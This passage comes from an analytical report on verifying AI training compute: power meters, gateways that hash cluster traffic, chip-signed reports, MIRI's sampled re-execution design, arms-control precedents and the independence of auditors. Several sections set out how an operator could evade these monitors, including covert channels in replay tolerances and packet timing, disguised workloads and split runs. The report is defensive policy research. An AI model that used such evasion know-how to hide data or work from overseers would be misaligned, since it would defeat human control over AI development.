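| Energy reading, re-running of declared work and the strictest other conditions | Up to 5.9% | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The first figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. The second is as large as the entire example run. Even under the strictest conditions, the verifier couldn't rule out a hidden run above the EU's 10^25 threshold. A power meter is therefore more useful for raising an alarm than for enforcing a limit on total training compute.

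### Recording what crosses the boundary

The operator of a secret training run eventually has to move the finished model out of the cluster, unless it plans to use the model there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all traffic that enters or leaves the cluster, so that the operator can later be asked to account for any of it.

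The proposed gateway device would sit on every connection between the cluster and the outside world. It would compute hashes of the traffic and send only these to the verifier, while the operator kept the original data. The verifier could later pick a hash at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility. For a chatbot's reply, the facility would run the model again on the same prompt and check that it produced the same reply and hash.

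Hidden messages could also travel in details that the hashes don't cover, such as the numbers that identify a connection or the timing of data packets. The gateway would replace those numbers with random ones that both sides helped to generate and release packets on a fixed schedule.

The operator needs to know that the verifier can't read its customers' conversations. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could identify the token by hashing all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and looking for a match. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

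They have estimated the cost of storage but haven't measured the cost of running the system. For a cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, they assume every token travels in its own 200-byte message. A year's output would take 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 28-terabyte hard drives. At €500 each, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier's hashes would need another 200 petabytes, which would cost about €3.6 million at the same price per drive.

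These figures are deliberately high for chatbot traffic, and more efficient storage could reduce them by several orders of magnitude. But they leave out the gateways, the secure facility and the staff, and they assume that most outgoing traffic is replies to customers. The MIRI working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists the actual mix of traffic at AI data centres as an open question.

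The proposal works only if there is no other way for data to leave the cluster, so someone would have to guard the building. It also requires the facility to reproduce replies exactly. Until it can, an operator could hide a message in the small numerical differences that the check has to tolerate when it re-runs the work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect exact replay to prevent most of this leakage, and some developers already use software that makes exact replay possible.

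### Reports signed by the chip

Unlike a power meter, a counter inside a chip could measure the chip's work directly, by adding up the operations it performs. The chip would sign the total with its secret key. The verifier could check the signatures, add up the totals for all the declared chips and compare the sum with the operator's report.

The counters already in the H100 also track memory accesses and data exchanged with other chips. Kimpson reports that researchers have used chip readings to recognise training with about 98% accuracy on nine types of GPU, but that detection fell to 43% against the most effective disguise. The readings also come from a system the operator controls, and Ansari notes that engineers designed the existing counters for debugging, not to resist tampering.

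Ansari describes two stronger designs. One would spread about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but no single barrier would protect them all. The other would put one security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure and route all of the chip's data through it. This would be easier to protect, but the whole design would depend on one component, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

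A valid signature shows which chip sent a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the chip counted correctly. A company might accept a regulator's assurance that it did, but a rival state would have to trust the chip's designer and factory. Researchers have demonstrated sabotage, hidden in the silicon's chemical make-up, that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

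### MIRI's design: record now, evaluate later

MIRI's system overview describes a design meant to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. The design uses devices like the gateway to record hashes of all traffic, and leaves the complicated work of interpreting the data until later.

When the verifier selects some hashes, the operator sends the matching data and a description of the work to an isolated facility inside its own data centre. The facility contains at least three small computer systems from different suppliers. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each system receives the same data, re-runs the work and checks whether it complied with the rules. If the systems agree, the facility releases a short verdict to both sides. If they disagree, it releases nothing and the parties investigate.

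The verifier doesn't have to trust the operator's computer, because the verifier's own computer must produce the same result. Nothing leaves the facility until the two systems have compared their results, which protects the operator's secrets from the verifier's computer. Optical splitters, which are little more than fused glass fibres, give both sides a copy of every outgoing message. Inspectors can examine a splitter under a microscope far more easily than they can examine a processor.

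Even the fast AI chips that re-run the work don't need to be trusted. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs but not the result the operator claimed, so a compromised chip can't just repeat the expected answer.

Evaluating random samples later limits the work of checking and lets the verifier recheck old records with better software. As with counting chips, about 3,000 samples are usually enough to catch at least one false record if 0.1% of the records are false, however large the cluster is. If each record represents the same amount of work, 0.1% of the records from a 100,000-chip cluster represents the work of 100 chips, which would need about 79 years to complete the example run.

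With such small samples, zero-knowledge proofs could also take less computing than the 1% sample considered earlier would suggest. The overview calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Proofs for larger models would take more computing.

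The design is still a working draft. The target is for the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built the whole system and measured its cost. Random samples test only traffic that the devices recorded, so guards and sensors would still have to prevent the operator from sending traffic by another route.

### How ready the instruments are

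| Tool | Who has tested it, and how | Main step still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Current probe on a chip | Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson, on H200 chips in a laboratory | Tests on large models and many chips |
| Power meter for a building | Kimpson and colleagues, in simulation | Measurements at a real data centre |
| Energy limit on hidden work | Kimpson and colleagues, on A100 chips | Tests on newer chips and whole clusters |
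| Traffic recording | Cankaya and colleagues, in a software simulation | A hardware prototype and attempts to defeat it |
| Signed reports of work done | No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter, according to Ansari | Development by chipmakers |
| MIRI's complete system | Nobody | A small demonstration |

Traffic recording may be closer to use than the table suggests, because many of its parts are already on sale. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled only about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, but these weren't designed for two sides that distrust each other.

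In April 2026, Ansari rated workload classification as ready for use where operators cooperate, but not yet where they try to deceive it. He also found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Later studies have begun to report such rates, but a small group of people produced these studies. Kimpson worked on the three newest power studies, and both H200 studies used equipment from the same company, Amodo Design. Cankaya led the traffic study and also wrote MIRI's overview. Independent teams should repeat this work before governments rely on it.

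### Approved models only, or permitted training too?

Governments could use these tools to check that chips run only models on an approved list. The verifier would regenerate a sample of replies with the approved weights and investigate any it couldn't reproduce. All training on those chips would break the rules, so nobody would have to decide which training runs were acceptable.

Inference is also easier to monitor than training. According to MIRI's overview, a verifier could monitor inference in units of a few hundred chips. To monitor training, it would need either a boundary around the whole cluster or a way to record the much heavier traffic between chips. The signature check that Kimpson tested also suits inference better, because if the reference recordings included permitted training, the monitor might accept prohibited training as well.

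*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests going further and making training impractical on monitored chips. One option is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, before the operator can save and transfer an updated model. Another is to reproduce outputs so precisely that hidden information could take up less than 0.01% of their capacity. According to the paper, either measure would probably stop training with current algorithms, and developers would need at least a year to find a way around it, unless AI greatly sped up their research. Governments might need about a year to put the measures in place.

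Both measures would require better tools than are now available. MIRI's overview estimates that a verified wipe of the working memory in a group of servers would take tens of minutes, so wiping it every few minutes would require a much faster method. Cankaya and colleagues put the hidden capacity left after current replay checks at roughly 0.5%. If the two percentages measure the same thing, replay would have to become about 50 times more precise.

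The main objection is that a complete ban on training goes further than many proposed rules. A company under a 15% cap on capabilities work could still train models, including ones for safety research, and the verifier would have to check that training. A verifier that checks only for approved models also learns little about what people use them for. An approved model could help design its successor, which Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to prevent. MIRI's overview describes the forbidden use of approved models as the hardest violation to defend against.

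Governments could start by restricting most clusters to running approved models and allowing training only at a few sites with more intensive inspections. This would let them use the simpler checks first while researchers worked on the harder ones. Until the harder checks were ready, auditors could examine each new model before adding it to the approved list. They could test what the model does, but they would need the developer's training records to find out how much compute was used to train it.

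## The outside conditions each method depends on

A verifier needs permission to enter a building before it can attach a probe to a power cable. Analysts can study satellite images without permission, but they learn far less about what the chips are doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. A state can use some of them alone, and the paper calls these national technical means, a term from Cold War arms treaties. Access-dependent methods require the agreement of the state under suspicion. Hardware-dependent methods require rules about how manufacturers build chips, so the countries where those manufacturers operate have to agree too.

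| Method | Group | What it requires | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Usable alone | Sites large enough to recognise | Analysts miss small or disguised sites |
| Customs and financial records | Usable alone | Chips that cross borders or pass through a few sellers | Home-made chips don't appear in the records |
| Employees who report violations | Usable alone | A safe way to reach the verifier | Silence is no evidence of compliance |
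| Electricity records | Usable alone only through spying | A utility that shares its data | The verifier has to rely on images |
| Inspections and chip counts | Access | A right of entry and the host's consent | The last count goes out of date |
| Cloud companies' reports and audits of use | Access | Good records and a duty to share them | The verifier may know how many chips exist but not who uses them |
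| Power meters and traffic recorders on site | Access | Permission to install and guard them | New readings stop, though old ones remain |
| Location checks, snapshots and signed chip reports | Agreed hardware | Chips with the right features, which both sides trust | Older and foreign chips go unmonitored |

Traffic recorders are special hardware, but inspectors can install them beside the chips, so they require the operator's permission rather than a chipmaker's help. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that engineers could design, build and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work, far sooner than new chip features could spread.

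### Permission to enter

A domestic regulator needs a law that gives it access to developers. Chinese rules let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A developer that kept its model for internal use would presumably fall outside those rules. Neither the Chinese rules nor US law gives independent evaluators a right to stay in a laboratory while it develops a model. METR's researchers are inside Anthropic only because the company invited them.

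Inspections between states require the host government's consent, and states may not use the inspection rights a treaty gives them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has detailed procedures for searching up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an explosion, but inspectors can't use them until the treaty enters into force.

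AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown lacks only politicians' consent. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. This would require no new technology. One commenter in a discussion of the article on the forum LessWrong, *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, objected that national security agencies would resist and that inspectors would never see classified sites. That is a serious gap, because a government could move the forbidden work to those sites.

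China has accepted international inspections of civil nuclear facilities. *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that the IAEA inspects them alongside Chinese regulators who lack real independence from the Communist Party but have provided competent technical checks. A country can accept inspections of civil reactors much more easily than inspections of AI laboratories, on which its future power may depend. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that would keep it permanently in second place, however good the inspectors are.

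### Chipmakers, utilities and cloud companies

Customs checks and chip features work best while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. It helps that TSMC makes 90% of them and that the Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines needed for the newest generation. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a factory's floor area, or the number of those machines it has, to estimate the most chips it could produce.

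This advantage would shrink if a rival state built its own supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that roughly a million H100-equivalents were unaccounted for worldwide. A state that secretly made a million a year would double that figure in its first year, and none of the new chips would pass through customs. It would also have little reason to add reporting features designed by a foreign government. China already distrusts such features. In 2025 it rebuked Nvidia after American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026).

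The MATCH Act, a US bill described in Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026), would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. This could keep production concentrated for longer, but it would also give China a stronger reason to develop its own equipment.

Even a complete agreement among chipmakers would not cover the chips they have already sold. If the world's stock doubled every year and every new chip had the agreed features, seven-eighths of the stock would have them after three years. But the original 20 million H100-equivalents would still exist, except for those that had broken down. Twenty million is enough for 200 clusters the size of the 100,000-chip example. Wasil and colleagues suggest retrofitting such chips or gradually phasing them out.

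A domestic regulator can compel utilities and cloud companies to cooperate, but a treaty between two rivals would also depend on third countries that host data centres for both. If companies there refused to share records, a verifier could turn to spies. But Wasil and colleagues warn that classified sources are a poor basis for a public accusation because other governments can't examine the evidence.

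### When a dangerous model needs less compute

Compute limits depend on the assumption that a serious violation needs a large site. Better algorithms weaken this assumption by letting developers get the same capability from less training. Better chips also weaken it because they need less electricity for the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this electricity requirement falls by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

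The next table shows how quickly the two trends could add up if the compute needed for a given capability halved every year. That rate is an illustration, not a forecast. In this example, the developer always trains for 29 days at 40% utilisation and starts with a cluster that draws about 100 MW.

| Years from now | Compute for the same capability (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
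| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 50,000 | 31 MW |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25,000 | 10 MW |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 12,500 | 3 MW |
| 4 | 6 × 10^24 | 6,250 | 1 MW |

After two years, the site has shrunk to roughly the size at which data centres become hard to tell from other buildings in satellite images. If the compute requirement fell by only a fifth a year, shrinking to that size would take a little over three years. A treaty with a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP would fail sooner, because the run would be legal after one year. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor many more sites, including ordinary businesses.

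Developers can also divide a run among several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have as many chips as the example cluster, but each would draw only about 5 MW. Concealing all twenty would still be difficult. If each had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the verifier would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. But if an operator used twenty declared sites that belong to different companies, the verifier would have to work out that their separate jobs were part of one run. For these reasons, MIRI considers indirect checks hard to make robust.

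How much algorithmic progress matters depends on what the compute limit is for. Companies with the largest clusters benefit from better algorithms too, so checking large sites can still show who is likely to be ahead. But if governments want to keep everyone below a certain level of capability, developers at sites they can't find will eventually be able to reach it. Governments could also restrict research on algorithms, but a few researchers testing ideas on a small cluster would be much harder to detect than a frontier training run.

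A developer can give an existing model new capabilities without a new training run by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which uses more inference compute. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay in the magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) therefore treats training compute as a useful warning sign for now but not as a permanent substitute for measuring capability.

### How conditions failed in arms control

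In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some events would need an inspection. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

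As Daley points out, neither number came from a scientific calculation. If there had been 100 unexplained events a year and inspectors had picked among them at random, three visits would have covered 3% and seven 7%. In practice, inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events. Even with better seismology, each government would still have had to decide how much risk to accept or how many foreign inspectors to admit.

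Getting Iraq's consent was much less of an obstacle, yet inspectors still missed its weapons programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the war, inspectors with far wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA had already been visiting. The agency could in principle ask for a special inspection of an undeclared place, but it had little information about where to look.

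The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear industry, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples that may contain traces of secret work. A compute verifier that could inspect only declared clusters would repeat the original mistake, because it could count every declared chip correctly and still miss undeclared ones.

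New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could confirm how many warheads a missile carried, which satellite images don't show. The two countries paused the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it was closing its facilities to inspectors. *FACTBOX*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, gives Moscow's explanation that sanctions had made it hard for Russian inspectors to fly to the United States, get transit visas and pay for services, so only the Americans would have been able to inspect.

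In 2023, Russia also stopped sending the data that the treaty required, although both sides said they were keeping to its limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The treaty expired in February 2026. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that talks on a replacement had not begun by late September. Whether or not Moscow's explanation was sincere, an inspection scheme evidently needs flights, visas and bank transfers as well as a treaty, and an unrelated dispute can cut these off.

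### Assurance against secrecy

Even a government that is complying has a further reason to refuse access. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war.

Inspection is more likely to expose secrets with some technologies than with others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so a satellite can photograph it without exposing anything else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines it may learn trade secrets.

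A large AI cluster is as hard to move as a missile silo, but the same chips may serve customers, train a new model and analyse intelligence for the army. To check one training run, a verifier might ask for chip lists, network traffic and details of the work. These could also reveal how quickly the state can gather compute for an emergency, which sites support the military and how a leading developer trains its models. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, concludes that methods for counting and capping weapons don't suit a general-purpose technology. Chips can still be counted, though, so this is a better argument that states would refuse limits than that nobody could check them.

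Daley's main argument is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. For example, an operator might agree to share its building's power readings, but offer only hourly averages because it worries that finer readings would reveal when it runs experiments. Kimpson and colleagues' method would then no longer work, because it needs about two readings a second to follow the rhythm of training. The verifier's government would have less evidence, and opponents of the agreement could use the uncertainty to demand visits, which the operator considers even more dangerous than the original readings.

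New AI tools may let the verifier detect training from less data, but they may also let it extract more secrets from the same data. An operator also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored readings ten years from now. Each improvement in monitoring could therefore make operators less willing to share data.

Domestic politics can also affect whether a verification method is accepted as adequate. During the nuclear test-ban debates, scientists knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but it was uncertain how practical this would be. Opponents of a ban could assume it would be easy and call the ban unverifiable, while supporters could stress the difficulties and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects similar disputes over how small a hidden training run a verifier must be able to detect.

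He proposes designing each instrument to report only whether the operator complied, and letting the operator check what the verifier collected and kept. Jointly trusted teams would also test how well the tools resist cheating, and publish the tools' error rates without explaining how to cheat. He expects this to slow the cycle rather than stop it. The comprehensive nuclear test ban is a precedent for working on the tools first. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of its monitoring system. AI verifiers would have to work much faster. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) also discuss research that both countries could trust, but note that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others.

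Negotiations could plausibly fail through the cycle Daley describes, but this isn't inevitable. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

### A hopeful answer from pessimistic assumptions

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work in detail.

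They still think states could verify rules about computing in data centres after a few years of serious effort, though not today. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which armies are especially reluctant to open to inspection. Like MIRI's design, their solution for data centres relies on hashes that commit the operator to a record of its work, but the later checks would take place in a data centre that both sides had helped to build and secure. Either the chips or nearby network equipment could produce the hashes, and states could use both so that a flaw in one wouldn't ruin the scheme.

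This answers some of Daley's concerns about secrecy, but only if the shared data centre is secure, and nobody has built one yet. The plan also still needs consent, because it relies on inspecting and continuously monitoring the hardware. Harack and colleagues are pessimistic, but not about political will, and they expect AI computing to remain largely unverifiable without it. Governments could make consent easier by keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive facilities, such as those housing advanced military hardware, so that inspectors wouldn't have to go near them.

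In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, expects that a treaty to stop training today, before verification tools are ready, would mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. His view seems right, because an inspector can confirm that a building has no power much more easily than confirm that its chips aren't training a model.

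### If cooperation ends

A state that loses access still has its satellites, its customs and financial records, and any human sources. It can use these to look for new data centres and detect large purchases, but it can no longer confirm how the chips are being used. Location checks might continue for a while if the chips stay online and the manufacturer still runs the servers. The operator could end these checks by disconnecting the chips, though the verifier would at least notice that they had stopped responding.

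The last chip count remains useful, but less so each year as the owner installs more efficient chips. If chip efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 each year, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could hold about 256,000 two years later on the same power supply.

Withdrawal does more damage to a repeated scheme than to a single audit because much of the scheme's value lies in future checks. Once an auditor has established how much compute went into a finished model, the developer can't undo that finding by refusing another visit. But a government that relies on monthly inspections to show that no prohibited run is under way loses that assurance as soon as the inspections stop. The government may also have accepted limits of its own because it expected the inspections to continue.

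A country's withdrawal from repeated inspections warns other governments, whereas a one-off audit can't provide this warning because nobody expects the auditor to return. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments had nearly four years' warning and still failed to prevent the test. Inspections can also stop for reasons other than cheating, as they did under New START during the pandemic, so governments need to decide in advance which interruptions they will treat as a breach.

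A compute agreement would leave far less time to respond. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, enough time for the example cluster to complete three consecutive 29-day runs. A compute agreement with the same notice period would need monitoring that continued until the last day, and a response that could begin within days if the operator switched the monitoring off early.

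## Who does the checking and what it costs

The indictment in the Super Micro case describes two inspections. In one, a Commerce Department officer came to the warehouse, where the defendants had allegedly put real serial numbers on replica servers. In the other, an auditor was allegedly elsewhere, at entertainment the buyer had paid for, while a member of the scheme filmed the servers. Attestation might have helped the officer, but no technique helps when the auditor doesn't visit the site.

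### Four kinds of verifier

| Verifier | Access | Expertise | Independence | How it could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Whatever the law allows, with penalties for refusal | Hard to keep, because companies pay more | Doesn't need the company's money, but answers to politicians | Staff rely on the company's explanations or hope for a job there |
| Accredited auditor that the company pays | Whatever the contract or a regulator requires | Can hire specialists and subcontract | Weak if the company can switch auditors | The auditor softens its findings to keep the client |
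| Evaluators embedded in the company | Close to an employee's | Potentially very high | Depends on who invites and funds them | They fear losing access, or start to think like colleagues |
| International inspectorate | Whatever the treaty allows and the host admits | Must recruit from many countries | No single government controls it | Member states cut its budget, reject inspectors or plant spies |

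A government agency has the strongest legal position but often lacks people who understand the technology. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, is unusually well staffed and funded, with more than 100 technical employees and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart has far less, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

A regulator without enough experts may delegate its checks to the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify more and more of its own aircraft, until Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Of the Boeing employees who certified on the agency's behalf, 39% felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A regulator that accepts an AI developer's own figure for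 training compute relies on the developer in much the same way.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight because private firms can pay more and expand faster, and dividing authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain business from such a system, including METR and Apollo Research, both nonprofits that evaluate AI models. But the paper describes in detail how private auditing has failed.

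Rival states need a different arrangement, because neither would rely on the other's agency or accept an auditor paid by the company it inspects. Brundage and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could act as intermediaries, but they expect the most demanding checks to need government involvement, security clearances and perhaps staff from several countries, which would make the arrangement much like an international inspectorate.

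### Who pays the auditor

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore stood to lose a lucrative client, and it was auditing some work it had helped design. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to inspect auditors. The board has repeatedly found auditors filling in checklists mechanically and paying too little attention to detail.

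Even honest financial auditors have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. They promise only "reasonable assurance" that there was none, though the public tends to think an audit guarantees it. This weak record matters a great deal for verifying compute use, because a hidden training run would be deliberate.

Accountants try to limit their dependence on any one client, and often treat getting 10% or 15% of their annual fees from one client as a warning level. Frontier AI has too few companies for this to work easily. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each.

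Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to having the audited company pay, though they don't recommend a particular one. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if an auditor overlooks a danger. That would work better for preventing accidents than for enforcing compute limits, because an insurer loses little if a client quietly exceeds a cap and nothing goes wrong. For compute limits, a levy that a regulator collects and distributes seems more suitable. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a 0.1% levy on such spending would raise about $18 million a year from that company alone.

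### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. They also estimate the cost of one engagement with one company, but call these estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Evidence about compute | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's word | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
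| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs, compute accounting and continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and short-notice visits | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

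In an AAL-1 review, a small team tests one AI system for a few weeks, reads documents the company provides and interviews some of its staff. The team might report that it found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It largely believes what the company tells it, so the review can reveal an obvious gap in the company's safeguards but can't show that the company has declared all its training.

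At AAL-4, the auditors assume the company will take every opportunity to cheat. Several teams work separately, so that one compromised team or tool can't spoil the result. They visit sites at short notice, interview staff and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Instruments monitor the systems between visits, and employees can earn a reward for revealing compute the company hasn't accounted for. Other experts attack the verification system to find its weaknesses.

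In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The date for AAL-4 looks optimistic, because Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need at least 18 months to develop the necessary on-chip mechanisms. The price also looks low, since AAL-4 adds extra teams and unannounced visits to everything in AAL-3.

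The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced ones. At either level, an auditor could miss an entire undeclared training run. These audits can still show that a company is careless or doesn't follow its own policies, but a government shouldn't treat them as proof that a company stayed within a compute limit.

Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency of checks to how fast things change. Auditors might examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each large training run when it happens, and monitor software settings continuously. Each certificate would state the assumptions behind it and lapse if any of them stopped being true. A certificate for a chip count, for example, could reasonably lapse when another 10,000 chips are delivered.

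### Laws and promises in 2026

The new American audit rules and promises mostly concern the safety of models, and none of them clearly requires anyone to verify compute.

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. According to an overview by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. That rule presumably bars the auditor from owning shares in the developer but not from charging it a fee.

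The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal use of models, but the list doesn't mention compute. An auditor would therefore probably examine compute only if the company had made a commitment about it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An AAL-2 audit could cost as much as the maximum fine for a first violation, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

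California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can check AI systems against state law, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. A version of AB 1405 published by CalMatters gives the state until January 2029 to open the registry, a year after the Illinois audits begin. A registry can help companies find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't require them to hire one.

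Anthropic's embedded evaluators have much deeper access. The six METR researchers have desks, company equipment and most of the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can ask them to redact narrow categories of information but can't veto their conclusions. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

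Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that an AI developer, unlike a bank, can tell the people inspecting it to leave.

Not all of Anthropic's evaluators are as independent as METR. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

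OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They can publish unfavourable findings, but they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

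Both schemes could eventually help a compute verifier, because someone inside the company can ask what a large job was for. But OpenAI's initial assessments focus on whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but nobody has announced that METR will reconcile Anthropic's chip-hours.

The White House Accord covers more companies but requires less of them. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its four layers of oversight are controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The text of these layers in The Western Journal's *White House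 Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) doesn't mention compute.

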